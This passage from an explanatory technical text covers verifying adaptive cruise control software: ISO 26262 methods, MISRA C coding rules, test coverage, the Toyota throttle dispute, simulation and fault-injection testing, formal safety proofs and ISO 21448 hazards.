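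The tables suit conventional code much better than neural networks, which an ACC may use to recognise vehicles in camera images. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that about 40 percent of the 2011 edition's unit-level methods do not apply to a trained model. For example, a rule against using the same variable name twice does not apply to a network. Salay and Czarnecki later weighted the methods by how strongly the standard recommends them. They found that, by this measure, only about a quarter of the verification methods remain usable if people cannot interpret the implementation, but almost all of the testing methods do. Without a complete specification, about half of each remain usable. A team therefore has good reason to keep neural networks out of the limiter.

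### Coding rules and MISRA C

C is a common language for vehicle controllers, but it accepts many statements that do not do what the programmer intended. Suppose the code for switching on the ACC contains the condition `if (brake_released = 1)`. The programmer meant to compare the variable with 1, which requires `==`, but a single equals sign sets the variable to 1. The condition is then always true, so the ACC could switch on while the driver is braking. MISRA C, a set of coding guidelines, advises against using an assignment in this way.

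It also restricts conversions between numeric types. Suppose the software stores relative speed in hundredths of a metre per second, and the vehicle ahead is 4 m/s slower, so the value is −400. If a programmer copies that value into a 16-bit variable that cannot hold negative numbers, it becomes 65,136, and the ACC calculates as if the vehicle ahead were pulling away at 651 m/s. The compiler may accept this conversion without a warning.

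According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, the MISRA C guidelines began when Ford and Land Rover found they were each writing rules for C in vehicle electronics. The first edition appeared in 1998 and the current one, MISRA C:2025, in March 2025. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* gives the number of rules as 223. ISO 26262 mentions MISRA C only as an example of a suitable guideline, so a team may use another guideline or adapt MISRA C to the project.

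MISRA C divides its rules into mandatory, required and advisory ones. A team may never break a mandatory rule, and it needs a formal deviation to break a required one. For example, a programmer may want to read the bytes of an incoming radar message directly as a C struct, which requires a pointer conversion that MISRA C forbids. The team must then record the rule, the place in the code, the reason for breaking the rule, what could go wrong and how the team prevents it. Someone with the necessary authority must approve the deviation. Advisory rules do not need a formal deviation, but the team should still document where it ignores them.

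MISRA C and ISO 26262 can also conflict. Older editions of MISRA C advised giving each function a single exit point. Qt reports that compliance with this rule is no longer expected in the 2025 edition, whereas ISO 26262 still highly recommends a single exit at every ASIL. A team that adopts the 2025 edition therefore has to justify departing from the ISO 26262 recommendation or keep enforcing the old rule.

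### What static analysis can find

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can check MISRA rules automatically, and ZVEI recommends doing so each time a programmer submits code. They also find unreachable code, endless loops and variables that the program reads before setting them.

More powerful tools use abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values. Suppose the software computes the time gap by dividing the clearance by the speed, and the speed can be from 0 to 70 m/s. The tool warns that the program may divide by zero. Tests that only cover motorway driving would never reveal this. But if an earlier check excludes a speed of zero and the tool does not take it into account, the warning is a false alarm that an engineer has to examine.

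Some MISRA C rules are decidable, meaning a tool can always determine whether code complies. For example, it can find every "goto" statement. Others are undecidable because compliance depends on what the program might do while running. No tool can determine for every program whether it will read a variable before setting it. The 2012 edition identifies which rules are decidable to help users interpret their tools' output, according to Schweitzer Online's *MISRA C*, a bookseller's description. AbsInt states that its analyser Astrée supports 222 of the 223 current rules. For an undecidable rule, support means that the tool checks for violations but may raise false alarms.

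Static analysis cannot find a mistake if the code is still sound C. The swapped sign from the first section, which makes the car accelerate towards a slower vehicle, breaks no coding rule. Neither does an acceleration limit of 4 m/s² where the requirement specifies 2 m/s². To find these mistakes, the team has to compare the code with its requirements.

### Unit tests for the limiter

The tables in Part 6 list several ways to derive test cases. Testers analyse the requirements, divide the inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, try values at the boundaries between classes, and use experience to guess where errors are likely. At a speed of 30 m/s and a time gap of 2 seconds, the boundary for SW-12 is a clearance of 60 metres. The following tests all start with a command to accelerate at 1 m/s².

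| Clearance | Vehicle ahead | Duration | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 m | Slower | Three cycles | No reaction |
| 59.9 m | Slower | Two cycles, then 60.1 m | No reaction, count returns to zero |
| 59.9 m | Slower | Three cycles | Acceleration blocked, fault reported |
| 59.9 m | Equally fast | Three cycles | No reaction |
| 59.9 m | Slower | Three cycles, then a braking command | Braking command passed on |

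If the programmer wrote "more than three violations" where SW-12 specifies three, the third test would reveal the mistake. The limiter would wait for a fourth cycle and take up to 80 milliseconds to detect the fault, when only 60 are allowed. A test that held the clearance at 40 metres for a full second and checked only the end result would miss the mistake.

In a fault injection test, the tester deliberately introduces a fault, for example by changing the limiter's bound in memory while the limiter is running. The limiter should then detect that the bound no longer matches its reversed copy. Normal inputs would never trigger the code that handles this mismatch.

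### Counting tests for coverage

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a unit activates the ACC only if four conditions are true: the driver is pressing the set button, the speed is high enough, the brake is released and no fault is stored. Each condition can be true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement. One test with all four conditions true is enough here, because the program then evaluates the decision and activates the ACC. Branch coverage requires each decision to evaluate to both true and false, so it needs a second test in which the ACC stays off.

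Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This takes five tests.

| Test | Set button pressed | Speed high enough | Brake released | No fault stored | ACC activates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
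| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Comparing test 1 with each of the others shows the effect of one condition. In general, a decision with n independent conditions joined by AND needs n + 1 tests. Ten conditions therefore need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

The extra tests can find dangerous errors. Suppose the programmer joined the last two conditions with OR, so that the ACC activates if the brake is released or no fault is stored. Tests 1 and 2 still produce the right results and achieve full branch coverage, but in test 4 the ACC activates while the driver is braking.

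But if the programmer forgot the fault check altogether, the code would contain only three conditions. Tests 1 to 4 would then all pass, and they would achieve 100 percent MC/DC because coverage measures only code that exists. Only a test derived from the requirement, such as test 5, would find the omission.

A gap in the requirement is harder to find. Suppose the set button jams in the pressed position. The driver brakes, which cancels the ACC, and then releases the pedal. All four conditions are now true, so the ACC switches itself back on. The code meets the requirement and passes tests of all 16 combinations, because each test checks a single moment and the danger arises from the sequence of events. The requirement should have specified a new press of the button.

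Two studies cited in *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) found mixed results for MC/DC. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied it to the software of a small scientific satellite and found important errors that functional testing had missed. Kandl and Kirner (2010) generated tests with the highest achievable MC/DC for a piece of automotive software, then inserted errors into the code. The tests found all the wrong values but missed 22 percent of the wrong variable names and 8 percent of the wrong logical operators. Each study covers only one program, so the percentages may not hold for others.

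Parasoft, another maker of test tools, describes 100 percent coverage as the norm for safety-critical software. A tool can help reach that figure by generating the missing tests from the code. However, a tool that reads only the code cannot determine what the program should do. Someone still has to work out the expected result of each test from the requirements, because expected results taken from the code would include the programmer's mistakes.

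### Integration and tests on the real controller

Software units that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. For example, the radar software might send the clearance in decimetres while the limiter reads it in metres. A clearance of 50 metres then arrives as 500, and the limiter treats it as safe. Testing each unit separately misses the error because each team used its own unit of length. Integration tests exercise the connections between software units. LDRA's *The ISO 26262 dilemma function coverage and call coverage* explains the two measures for this phase. Function coverage records whether the tests ran every function, and call coverage records whether they ran every call from one function to another. ISO 26262 recommends both at ASIL A and B and highly recommends them at C and D.

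The team must also check for unspecified functions. For example, a workshop command that sets the acceleration directly may remain in the production software only if it does not compromise the safety requirements.

Programmers often run early tests on an ordinary computer, which may calculate differently from the controller. Suppose the limiter multiplies a time gap of 200 hundredths of a second by a speed of 300 tenths of a metre per second. The result should be 60,000 millimetres, or 60 metres, but a controller that uses 16-bit numbers with a maximum of 32,767 can produce −5,536. The actual clearance is never negative, so it would never fall below this value and the limiter would never intervene. ISO 26262 requires the team to analyse such differences and plan extra tests on the target hardware.

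The last phase of Part 6 tests the complete software in its target environment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real ACC controller receives simulated radar and wheel signals from a computer that also calculates how the car would respond. The team can then check whether the limiter detects a fault within 60 milliseconds while the processor is busy with other tasks. Hardware-in-the-loop tests and tests with a network of several controllers are highly recommended at every ASIL, according to Synopsys. Tests in a vehicle are recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

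### Calibration data, reuse and updates

Carmakers often use the same ACC software in several models and adapt it with data. Configuration data determine what goes into the program when the team builds it, such as support for a manual gearbox. Calibration data are values that engineers set afterwards, such as the controller's k₁ and k₂ or the limiter's bound. A bound of 20 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² is as dangerous in a data file as in the code. Part 6 therefore requires a specification for both kinds of data and evidence that the values meet the requirements at the relevant ASIL. For example, the team could program the software to reject any bound above 2 m/s² for motorway speeds.

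A supplier may develop a reusable software component without knowing which car it will go into, so it has to make assumptions about how the component will be used. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier provides a safety manual with the conditions for its use. If one condition is that another program calls a message-checking component every 10 milliseconds, the ACC team has to make sure that this happens.

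After an update, the team must work out which earlier results are still valid. Suppose new radar software averages the clearance over five cycles of 20 milliseconds to smooth out noise. The limiter's code has not changed, but its input now lags by about 40 milliseconds, so the team must repeat the timing analysis for SW-12. The links between requirements, code and tests help the team trace such effects. An automated build system can then repeat the old tests, but it cannot detect that the update needs a new one.

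### Whether coding rules reduce defects

In a Business Wire announcement of MISRA C:2025, the chair of the MISRA C working group attributed many vulnerabilities to developers taking shortcuts. In this view, complying with MISRA C helps developers avoid many pitfalls and makes code easier to test and maintain. The evidence that compliance reduces defects is weaker than this suggests.

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, compared violations of MISRA C:2004 with recorded faults in an industrial project that developed software for watching television on mobile devices. They used the project's history to identify faulty lines, meaning those that programmers had changed to fix a fault. The code violated 72 rules. Violations of only 9 of these rules predicted faulty lines significantly better than chance, and violations of 29 never coincided with a known fault.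 Overall, violations and faults were negatively correlated.

They also warned that enforcing all the rules could make software less reliable, because any change to working code may introduce a fault. In a 2009 follow-up study, they added a second project and found that the useful rules differed between the two. They therefore advised teams to choose rules based on their own fault history.

MISRA C may still be useful for an ACC despite these results. The studies compare places in existing code, so they cannot measure how many faults programmers avoided by following the rules from the start. They also concern an edition that MISRA has since revised several times, partly to make the rules more precise. The results do weaken the case for using a violation count to measure safety. One assignment in the condition that activates the ACC matters more than a thousand violations of a naming rule.

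Some rules have benefits that fault counts do not measure. Banning recursion, for example, allows a tool to calculate the maximum stack memory a program will need. If a program uses recursion, that amount depends on how many times a function calls itself, which may be impossible to determine in advance. Maximum stack use became an important question in a dispute over Toyota's throttle software.

### The Toyota throttle dispute

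In the 2000s, drivers in the United States reported that their Toyota cars had accelerated on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked NASA to investigate whether the electronic throttle control could also be responsible. In these cars, software reads the pedal's position and controls a motor that opens the throttle, so a software fault could in principle accelerate the car.

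NASA's engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011, they reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the large throttle openings drivers had described, but said this did not prove such a fault impossible.

Experts for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota* reached a different conclusion. The case concerned a 2007 crash in Oklahoma in which a 2005 Camry failed to stop and a passenger died. Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, studied the code with a team for about 18 months and testified in October 2013. According to Barr, a single changed bit in memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle, and the car's monitoring might not detect the failure. When the experts stopped this task on a test car, the throttle could remain open. Philip Koopman, a software safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University,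 criticised the development process and the use of about 10,000 global variables, which many parts of the program could change.

| Question | NASA | Plaintiffs' experts |
|---|---|---|
| How full can the stack get? | 41 percent, a figure from Toyota | 94 percent, not counting recursion |
| Does the main memory correct changed bits? | Yes, according to Toyota's information | No |
| How often does the code violate MISRA C? | 7,134 violations of 35 rules | 81,514 violations of the 2004 edition |
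| Can the software cause dangerous acceleration? | No such fault found, but not ruled out | Yes |

Much of the disagreement comes from the first two rows, because NASA relied on information that made memory corruption look less likely. The MISRA figures differ mainly because the experts checked more rules. Neither figure shows that a particular violation caused a crash.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded 3 million dollars in damages. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages, and Toyota denied that its software was defective. The experts had shown how the software could fail. They could not prove that it had failed in this car, since a changed bit leaves no trace once the system restarts, but a civil jury only has to decide which explanation is more likely.

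The Camry's developers could not have followed ISO 26262, because it did not yet exist. Several methods in today's Part 6 address the weaknesses that the experts described. Avoiding recursion makes stack use easier to calculate, and an evaluation of memory use would probably have revealed how little memory was left. A fault injection test that stopped each task in turn could have shown which failures the monitoring missed. The standard highly recommends the last two methods only at ASIL D. A team with an ASIL C throttle or ACC function could leave them out if it justified its other methods.

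## Testing and proving that the controller keeps a safe distance

Code that passes every unit test can still bring an ACC vehicle too close to the vehicle ahead, because the distance also depends on the brakes, the sensors and the other driver. Engineers therefore test the controller together with a car and its surroundings, first in simulation. They can also prove mathematically that the controller avoids collisions under certain assumptions.

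### From simulation to the road

In an in-the-loop test, the controller's commands control a simulated car, whose motion determines the controller's next inputs. A test with fixed inputs can show that the ACC requests braking, but not whether the braking is enough. As development continues, the team replaces the simulated parts with real ones.

| Stage | What is real | A mistake that this stage can reveal for the first time |
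|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing: the controller is still a diagram or formula | The value of k₂ is too small, so the car brakes too gently |
| Software in the loop | The program code, on an office computer | The code rounds relative speed to whole metres per second, so the braking command jumps in steps of 0.4 m/s² |
| Hardware in the loop | The ACC controller with its own processor and network connections | The processor is overloaded and sends the braking command 100 milliseconds late |
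| Test track | The whole car | The brakes respond 0.3 seconds later than the simulation assumed, which costs 9 metres at 30 m/s |
| Public road | The traffic as well | Other drivers cut in more closely than in any test scenario |

Running the same scenario at two neighbouring stages helps locate a mistake. Suppose the car stops 8 metres behind the vehicle ahead in the model test, but only 3 metres behind it in the test of the program code. The control formula is the same in both tests, so the team should look for the mistake in the code.

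Later stages of testing are slower and more expensive, so they can cover fewer scenarios. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes an approval procedure for Singapore in which assessors first review the developer's safety documents and then test the vehicle in simulation. A vehicle that meets the pass thresholds in simulation goes on to a test track and public roads, where it faces only a subset of the simulated scenarios. The scenarios include some derived from recorded traffic and others in which a component fails.

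Road driving alone cannot replace the earlier stages. It would require an enormous distance, and Schildbach points out that, strictly speaking, the developers could not change the system while the tests were running.

### Fault injection with a frozen radar distance

Engineers can also inject faults into the complete loop. Besides the false speed readings described earlier, Varadarajan and colleagues suggest injecting faulty driver inputs and incorrect throttle movement. They use a model so that the team can correct the design early.

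A radar fault that freezes the reported distance is hard to detect because each message looks normal. A hardware-in-the-loop test can reproduce this fault with an extra computer between the simulated radar and the ACC controller. The computer replaces the distance in every message with the last correct value but leaves the relative speed correct. It also updates the checksum and message counter, so the messages pass the communication checks.

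Suppose the clearance signal freezes at 60 metres while both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, with a time gap of 2 seconds. The vehicle ahead then slows to 20 m/s at 2 m/s². The simple controller from the first section slows the ACC vehicle, because it still receives the relative speed. But at 22 m/s it computes 0.05 × (60 − 44) + 0.4 × (20 − 22) = 0 and stops braking. The ACC vehicle keeps approaching at 2 m/s and hits the vehicle ahead about 25 seconds after that vehicle began to slow. The limiter does not intervene, because it also receives a clearance of 60 metres when only 44 are necessary.

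To catch this fault, the ACC needs a plausibility check that compares changes in the reported clearance with the relative speed. The check reports a fault if the relative speed implies that the vehicles have moved 1 metre closer but the reported clearance has not changed. In this example, that happens about 1.1 seconds after the vehicle ahead starts braking, when the true clearance is still 59 metres.

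The team records when the check reports the fault, what the ACC then requests, whether the driver gets a warning and how small the true clearance becomes. The true clearance must come from the simulation, because the ACC's own log contains the frozen value. The car could pass if it meets all of these criteria:

- The ACC reports the fault within 1.5 seconds of the clearance value becoming wrong.
- It then requests no acceleration, continues any braking and warns the driver.
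- The true clearance never falls below the ISO 15622 minimum.
- The same drive without the fault triggers no alarm.

A frozen value is still correct while both vehicles travel at the same speed, so no check could detect the fault during that time. The time limit therefore starts when the value becomes wrong.

A fixed distance is a poor pass criterion because the clearance that ISO 15622 requires increases with speed. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), a study of which tests to repeat after a software update, counts an ACC test as failed if the clearance falls below a set threshold, which is 20 metres in its experiments. ISO 15622 requires a time gap of at least 0.8 seconds in steady following, which is 24 metres at 30 m/s and 8 metres at 10 m/s. An ACC could therefore pass the test at 30 m/s with less clearance than the standard requires, or fail it at 10 m/s while complying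 with the standard.

The same method can imitate an attack. In *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), the simulated attacker adds a constant amount to the ACC vehicle's reported speed for a fixed period. Each run starts with a clearance 10 percent above the calculated safe distance, so an unsafe start cannot cause a collision.

### How much clearance two braking cars need

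Suppose the vehicle ahead is travelling at speed u and brakes at B until it stops. It covers u² ÷ 2B. The ACC vehicle first continues at its own speed v for a reaction time r and covers v × r. It then brakes at b and covers another v² ÷ 2b. To stop without a collision, it needs

clearance > v × r + v² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

This formula compares only the final positions. That is enough if both vehicles start at the same speed and the ACC vehicle brakes no harder than the vehicle ahead, because the clearance then never grows before both have stopped.

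If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the ACC vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² after 0.5 seconds, the ACC vehicle needs a gap of about 87 metres to avoid a collision. It travels 15 metres before braking and 128.6 metres while braking, while the vehicle ahead travels 56.3 metres before stopping (15 + 128.6 − 56.3 ≈ 87). The required gap depends heavily on how hard the vehicle ahead brakes.

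| Braking of the vehicle ahead | Clearance needed at 30 m/s | Equivalent time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | 15 m | 0.5 s |
| 5 m/s² | 54 m | 1.8 s |
| 8 m/s² | 87 m | 2.9 s |

At 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives only 45 metres of clearance, but the ACC vehicle needs 87 metres even if it brakes at full strength immediately. With 45 metres, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 17 m/s (62 km/h), even though the ACC has worked as specified. In practice, braking builds up gradually, and at the ISO 15622 jerk limit of 2.5 m/s³ the required clearance rises to 108 metres.

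A manufacturer could avoid this collision by enforcing a time gap of more than 3 seconds, but other cars would often pull into the space. Braking harder would exceed the ISO 15622 limit. An ACC that stays within its limits therefore relies on the driver or on automatic emergency braking. The driver can prevent the collision by braking at 8 m/s² no later than 2.5 seconds after the vehicle ahead starts to brake. Without the ACC's gentler braking in the meantime, the driver would have only 1.5 seconds.

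Emergency braking is less dependable at this speed. *Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026) tested two production cars in March 2026 by driving them towards a stationary dummy car on a Dutch test track. A run succeeded if the car stopped without the safety driver having to intervene. In the standard runs, emergency braking always succeeded below 40 km/h but became less reliable at higher speeds. The team could confidently test it only up to 80 km/h, well below the 108 km/h in the example.

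ACC succeeded in almost all standard runs, though somewhat less often above 80 km/h. In some of these runs, the car braked harder than 5 m/s², which is more than ISO 15622 allows an ACC to sustain at any speed, so emergency braking may have contributed to the ACC's success.

The driver, who controlled the speed in the emergency braking runs, may also have affected the results of the track tests. Cellina and colleagues compared five failures with seven successes and found that the approach speed had varied about six times as much in the failures. The sample is small and does not show that the variation caused the failures. Still, a simulation in which every car approaches at a constant speed could not have revealed this pattern.

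### Searching for the scenario that breaks a requirement

Testers cannot try every combination of speed, clearance and braking. In search-based testing, a program uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next scenario. The program needs a score, such as the smallest clearance during a run, that shows how close the run came to breaking the requirement.

In the earlier 45-metre example, the ACC vehicle stops 30 metres behind the vehicle ahead if that vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². The gap shrinks to 14 metres at 4 m/s² and to only 1.4 metres at 4.5 m/s². A tester who recorded only passes and failures would see three identical passes. The search program uses the falling score to choose harder braking, tries 5 m/s² and finds a collision. Real searches vary many quantities at once, for example with evolutionary algorithms, which combine and alter the most dangerous scenarios found so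 far.

Lambertenghi (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, starts tests from near misses in the middle of a simulation instead of changing only the simulation's initial conditions. This method found collisions of automated vehicles 2.49 times as fast as random testing. But fast searches may keep finding variations of the same accident, and *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the limited variety of scenarios as a continuing weakness of search-based methods.

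Random testing of an ACC system can miss a problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) starts with a set of speeds and clearances from which a car should be able to avoid a collision if it can brake at 8 m/s². In the simulation, the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The probability of a collision, estimated from 100 million random samples, is 0.845 percent. A team that ran 100 random tests would therefore have a 43 percent chance of seeing no collision.

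Nearly all the failures lie in a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set. The study uses earlier results to locate this region, takes more samples there, and gives those samples less weight so that the extra sampling does not inflate the estimated probability of failure. This kind of search can find a dangerous scenario, but one may still exist even if the search finds none.

### A proof for any number of cars

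Formal verification covers every case that a mathematical model allows. ISO 26262 recommends it for software units only at ASIL C and D, and does not "highly recommend" it at any level, so a team can complete even an ASIL D project without a proof if it justifies its other methods. A proof for the limiter might show that its code never passes on a value above 2 m/s². A proof that cars do not collide requires a model that also includes their motion.

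Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, began with two cars on a straight lane. The car in front may accelerate or brake at any time, within physical limits. The follower may always brake, but may choose freely only if its clearance satisfies

clearance > v² ÷ 2b + (A ÷ b + 1) × (A × r² ÷ 2 + v × r) − u² ÷ 2B

This is the stopping condition from above, extended to a follower that accelerates at up to A during the reaction time. The follower then travels farther before braking and brakes from a higher speed. With A = 2 m/s² and the other values unchanged, the required clearance rises from 87 to 96 metres.

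The theorem states that if the follower starts far enough behind to stop safely, the cars never collide. The proof shows that every permitted decision preserves this safe stopping distance until the next one, so the distance remains safe after any number of decisions. Loos and colleagues checked the argument with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

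They then extended the result to any number of cars and lanes. Reaction delays do not add up along a line of cars, because each car keeps enough room to stop whatever the car in front does. A car may enter a lane only if it has a safe distance in front and behind. The theorem rules out collisions but does not guarantee string stability, so a small change in speed could still grow along the line.

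The proof makes demanding assumptions: every car receives accurate information within the reaction time and knows which car is directly ahead, acceleration commands take effect immediately, and the lanes are straight. Loos and colleagues left sensor inaccuracy and curves to future work. Symbolaris' *Adaptive Cruise Control*, a web page with the proof files, includes a traffic simulation, but only as a visual aid.

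They also assume that every car can use its emergency brakes. With b = 7 m/s² instead of 3.5 m/s², their condition requires only 28 metres at 30 m/s, which ordinary time gaps allow. The theorem therefore does not show that an ACC limited to 3.5 m/s² is safe at those gaps.

To turn such a model into a working controller, *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* first describes a general class of safe controllers, then proves that a more specific design belongs to that class. The design was the basis for an implementation in Simulink, a widely used modelling tool.

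### Calculating a controller from the specification

In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) translated requirements from the 2010 edition of ISO 15622 into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always or eventually be true. They then calculated a controller that satisfies those requirements, rather than checking an existing one. The time gap must always be at least 1 second, and the ACC must eventually reach the driver's chosen speed or time gap. It may brake at no more than 0.3 g, about 2.9 m/s².

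The calculation starts with all combinations of speed and clearance that currently satisfy the requirements. It removes every combination from which the vehicle ahead could force a violation in the next half second, whatever the ACC did, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining combinations form the safe set. From any of them, the ACC always has a command that keeps it within the set.

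Nilsson and colleagues used two methods for this calculation. One describes the safe set with flat-sided shapes and took less than two minutes on a desktop computer. The other divides speeds and distances into a grid and took more than three days, but can handle more complicated requirements.

The guarantee depends on assumed limits on the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. In the main calculation, that vehicle travels at no more than 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 0.97 m/s². A second version raises the limits to 35 m/s and 3 m/s², which makes the safe set smaller because the ACC has to drive more cautiously. Neither version covers harder braking, such as 8 m/s².

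Nilsson and colleagues tested both controllers in Simulink and in CarSim, a much more detailed vehicle simulator. In one scenario, a car pulled in 30 metres ahead and slowed down, and both controllers met all the requirements. They also ran the controllers on a radio-controlled car, at 100 decisions per second. This test showed that the calculations are fast enough for real-time use, but gave little evidence about the brakes of a full-size car.

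Writing the requirements in logic exposed an ambiguity in the standard. "Maintaining" a time gap could mean never going below it or staying close to it, and these readings lead to different controllers. A proof can also show that a controller meets a different requirement from the one in the standard. For example, Nilsson and colleagues required the minimum time gap at every moment, while the 2018 edition of ISO 15622 lets the clearance fall below the minimum temporarily.

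### When the car does not match the model

The main objection to these proofs is that they apply to a model, not to the car. Schildbach notes that control design generally relies on idealised assumptions that do not always hold in operation. Worn brakes or a wet road can invalidate a proof even if the code is unchanged. In the importance sampling study, the supposedly safe set contained collisions because the braking was weaker than assumed.

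A monitor can check a proof's conditions while the car is driving. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, built one for a neural network that chooses whether to brake, accelerate or do neither. They proved a stopping rule similar to the one above, then derived the monitor from the proof. Before each command takes effect, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop in time afterwards. If not, the monitor brakes instead.

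In 1,000 simulated runs behind a car that braked hard, the network crashed 996 times without the monitor and never with it. All runs started when the following car could still stop safely, so the result does not cover another car cutting in too closely.

Their work also shows that a proof can help find failures that testing misses. They trained a second network with more examples of hard braking, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. An exhaustive search for violations of the proved rule then found more than 11,000 regions of unsafe behaviour. When they simulated ordinary traffic starting from these regions, the car controlled by the network crashed 4,852 times.

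But the simulator did not always match its written specification. In its default configuration, a "brake" command could make the car accelerate. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s would lower its target to 15 m/s and speed up to reach it. Some crashes also disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in smaller time steps. When a proof and a simulation disagree, therefore, either one could be wrong.

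Prebet and colleagues had also planned to check whether the surrounding traffic behaved as the proof assumed. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have disabled one of their two safeguards in most situations, so they replaced it with a weaker check of whether the car was still in the proved safe region. The stricter check is useful only if the model is realistic enough to pass it most of the time.

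Another approach is to increase the safety margin when the model's predictions become less accurate. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, predict the motion of both vehicles 0.1 seconds ahead and compare the prediction with what happens. If the errors grow, for example because the car is heavily loaded on a slope, their filter requires a larger clearance. It changes the ACC's command only as much as necessary to maintain that clearance.

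In 2,400 simulated trials, the car with the adaptive filter kept the required clearance throughout in 94.3 percent of cases, compared with 74.4 percent for a filter that used a single model of the car. No method caused a collision. A filter that had no adaptive margin and guarded against eight combinations of vehicle mass, slope and engine and brake response succeeded in 99 percent of the trials. In a separate comparison, the adaptive filter needed about a fifth less computing time than this filter but was again less safe. All the filters received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which a real radar cannot provide.

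A monitor is not enough if the ACC no longer has room to brake safely. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² when the proof allows for only 3 m/s², a monitor may detect this at once, but with a clearance of 45 metres the ACC's own braking is already insufficient. Nilsson and colleagues propose using the calculated safe set to decide when to hand over to emergency braking, so that the ACC can do so as soon as the car leaves the set, before a collision is imminent.

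## Hazards that arise when nothing has failed

Suppose the specification of an ACC requires the software to discard, above 29 m/s (105 km/h), every object that the radar has never detected moving. The programmer implements this correctly and the unit tests pass. On a motorway, the ACC vehicle approaches a broken-down car at 33 m/s. The radar detects the car 150 metres ahead and measures a relative speed of −33 m/s, so the software classifies the object as stationary and discards it. The controller receives no data about the car and keeps the set speed. Unless the driver intervenes, the cars collide 4.5 seconds after the radar detects the broken-down car.

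Production cars have similar rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes one in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the car's ACC does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, which is also one reason ISO 15622 exempts stationary objects.

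### Why this is not a malfunction

ISO 26262 defines a malfunction as a deviation from the design intent, but in the hazards described here, the ACC does what its designers intended. The introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses the faults that make a system depart from it.

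The methods of ISO 26262 would therefore not remove the danger. Developing the filter to ASIL D, inspecting every line and reaching full test coverage would make the software discard the broken-down car more reliably.

ISO acknowledges that such a weakness could be called a systematic fault, since someone made a poor decision in the specification, but it keeps the two separate because the remedies differ. A team can find a swapped sign by checking the code against the requirements, but to find a bad requirement it has to look for traffic situations in which behaviour that meets the requirements is dangerous.

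### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 applies to systems that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, including driver assistance as simple as ACC. It defines two kinds of functional insufficiency, its term for a weakness that can lead to a hazard even when nothing has failed. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. ISO gives the example of an incomplete specification of the following distance, which leaves an ACC too close to the vehicle ahead. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor.

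An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In the opening example, the insufficiency is the filter, and the triggering condition is a stationary vehicle in the lane when the ACC car is travelling at more than 29 m/s. The ACC then maintains the car's speed, which is the hazardous behaviour. For someone to get hurt, the driver must also fail to brake in time.

ISO 21448 distinguishes two ways drivers can contribute to a hazard. Using a motorway ACC in a city, where it may meet a stop sign it cannot detect, is direct misuse and can itself be a triggering condition. Not watching the road is indirect misuse, because it makes the ACC's mistakes harder to correct but does not cause them. The team has to consider both kinds of misuse if they are reasonably foreseeable. Deliberate tampering is outside the standard's scope.

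A car may have a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, and that camera can have its own insufficiencies. An accident may then require two triggering conditions at once, one that defeats the ACC's perception and one that defeats the driver monitoring.

### The four areas and the path to release

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

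| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: following a car on a dry, straight motorway | Area 2: a stopped car in the lane above 29 m/s |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual trailer that the ACC happens to handle well | Area 3: an unusual trailer that the radar does not detect |

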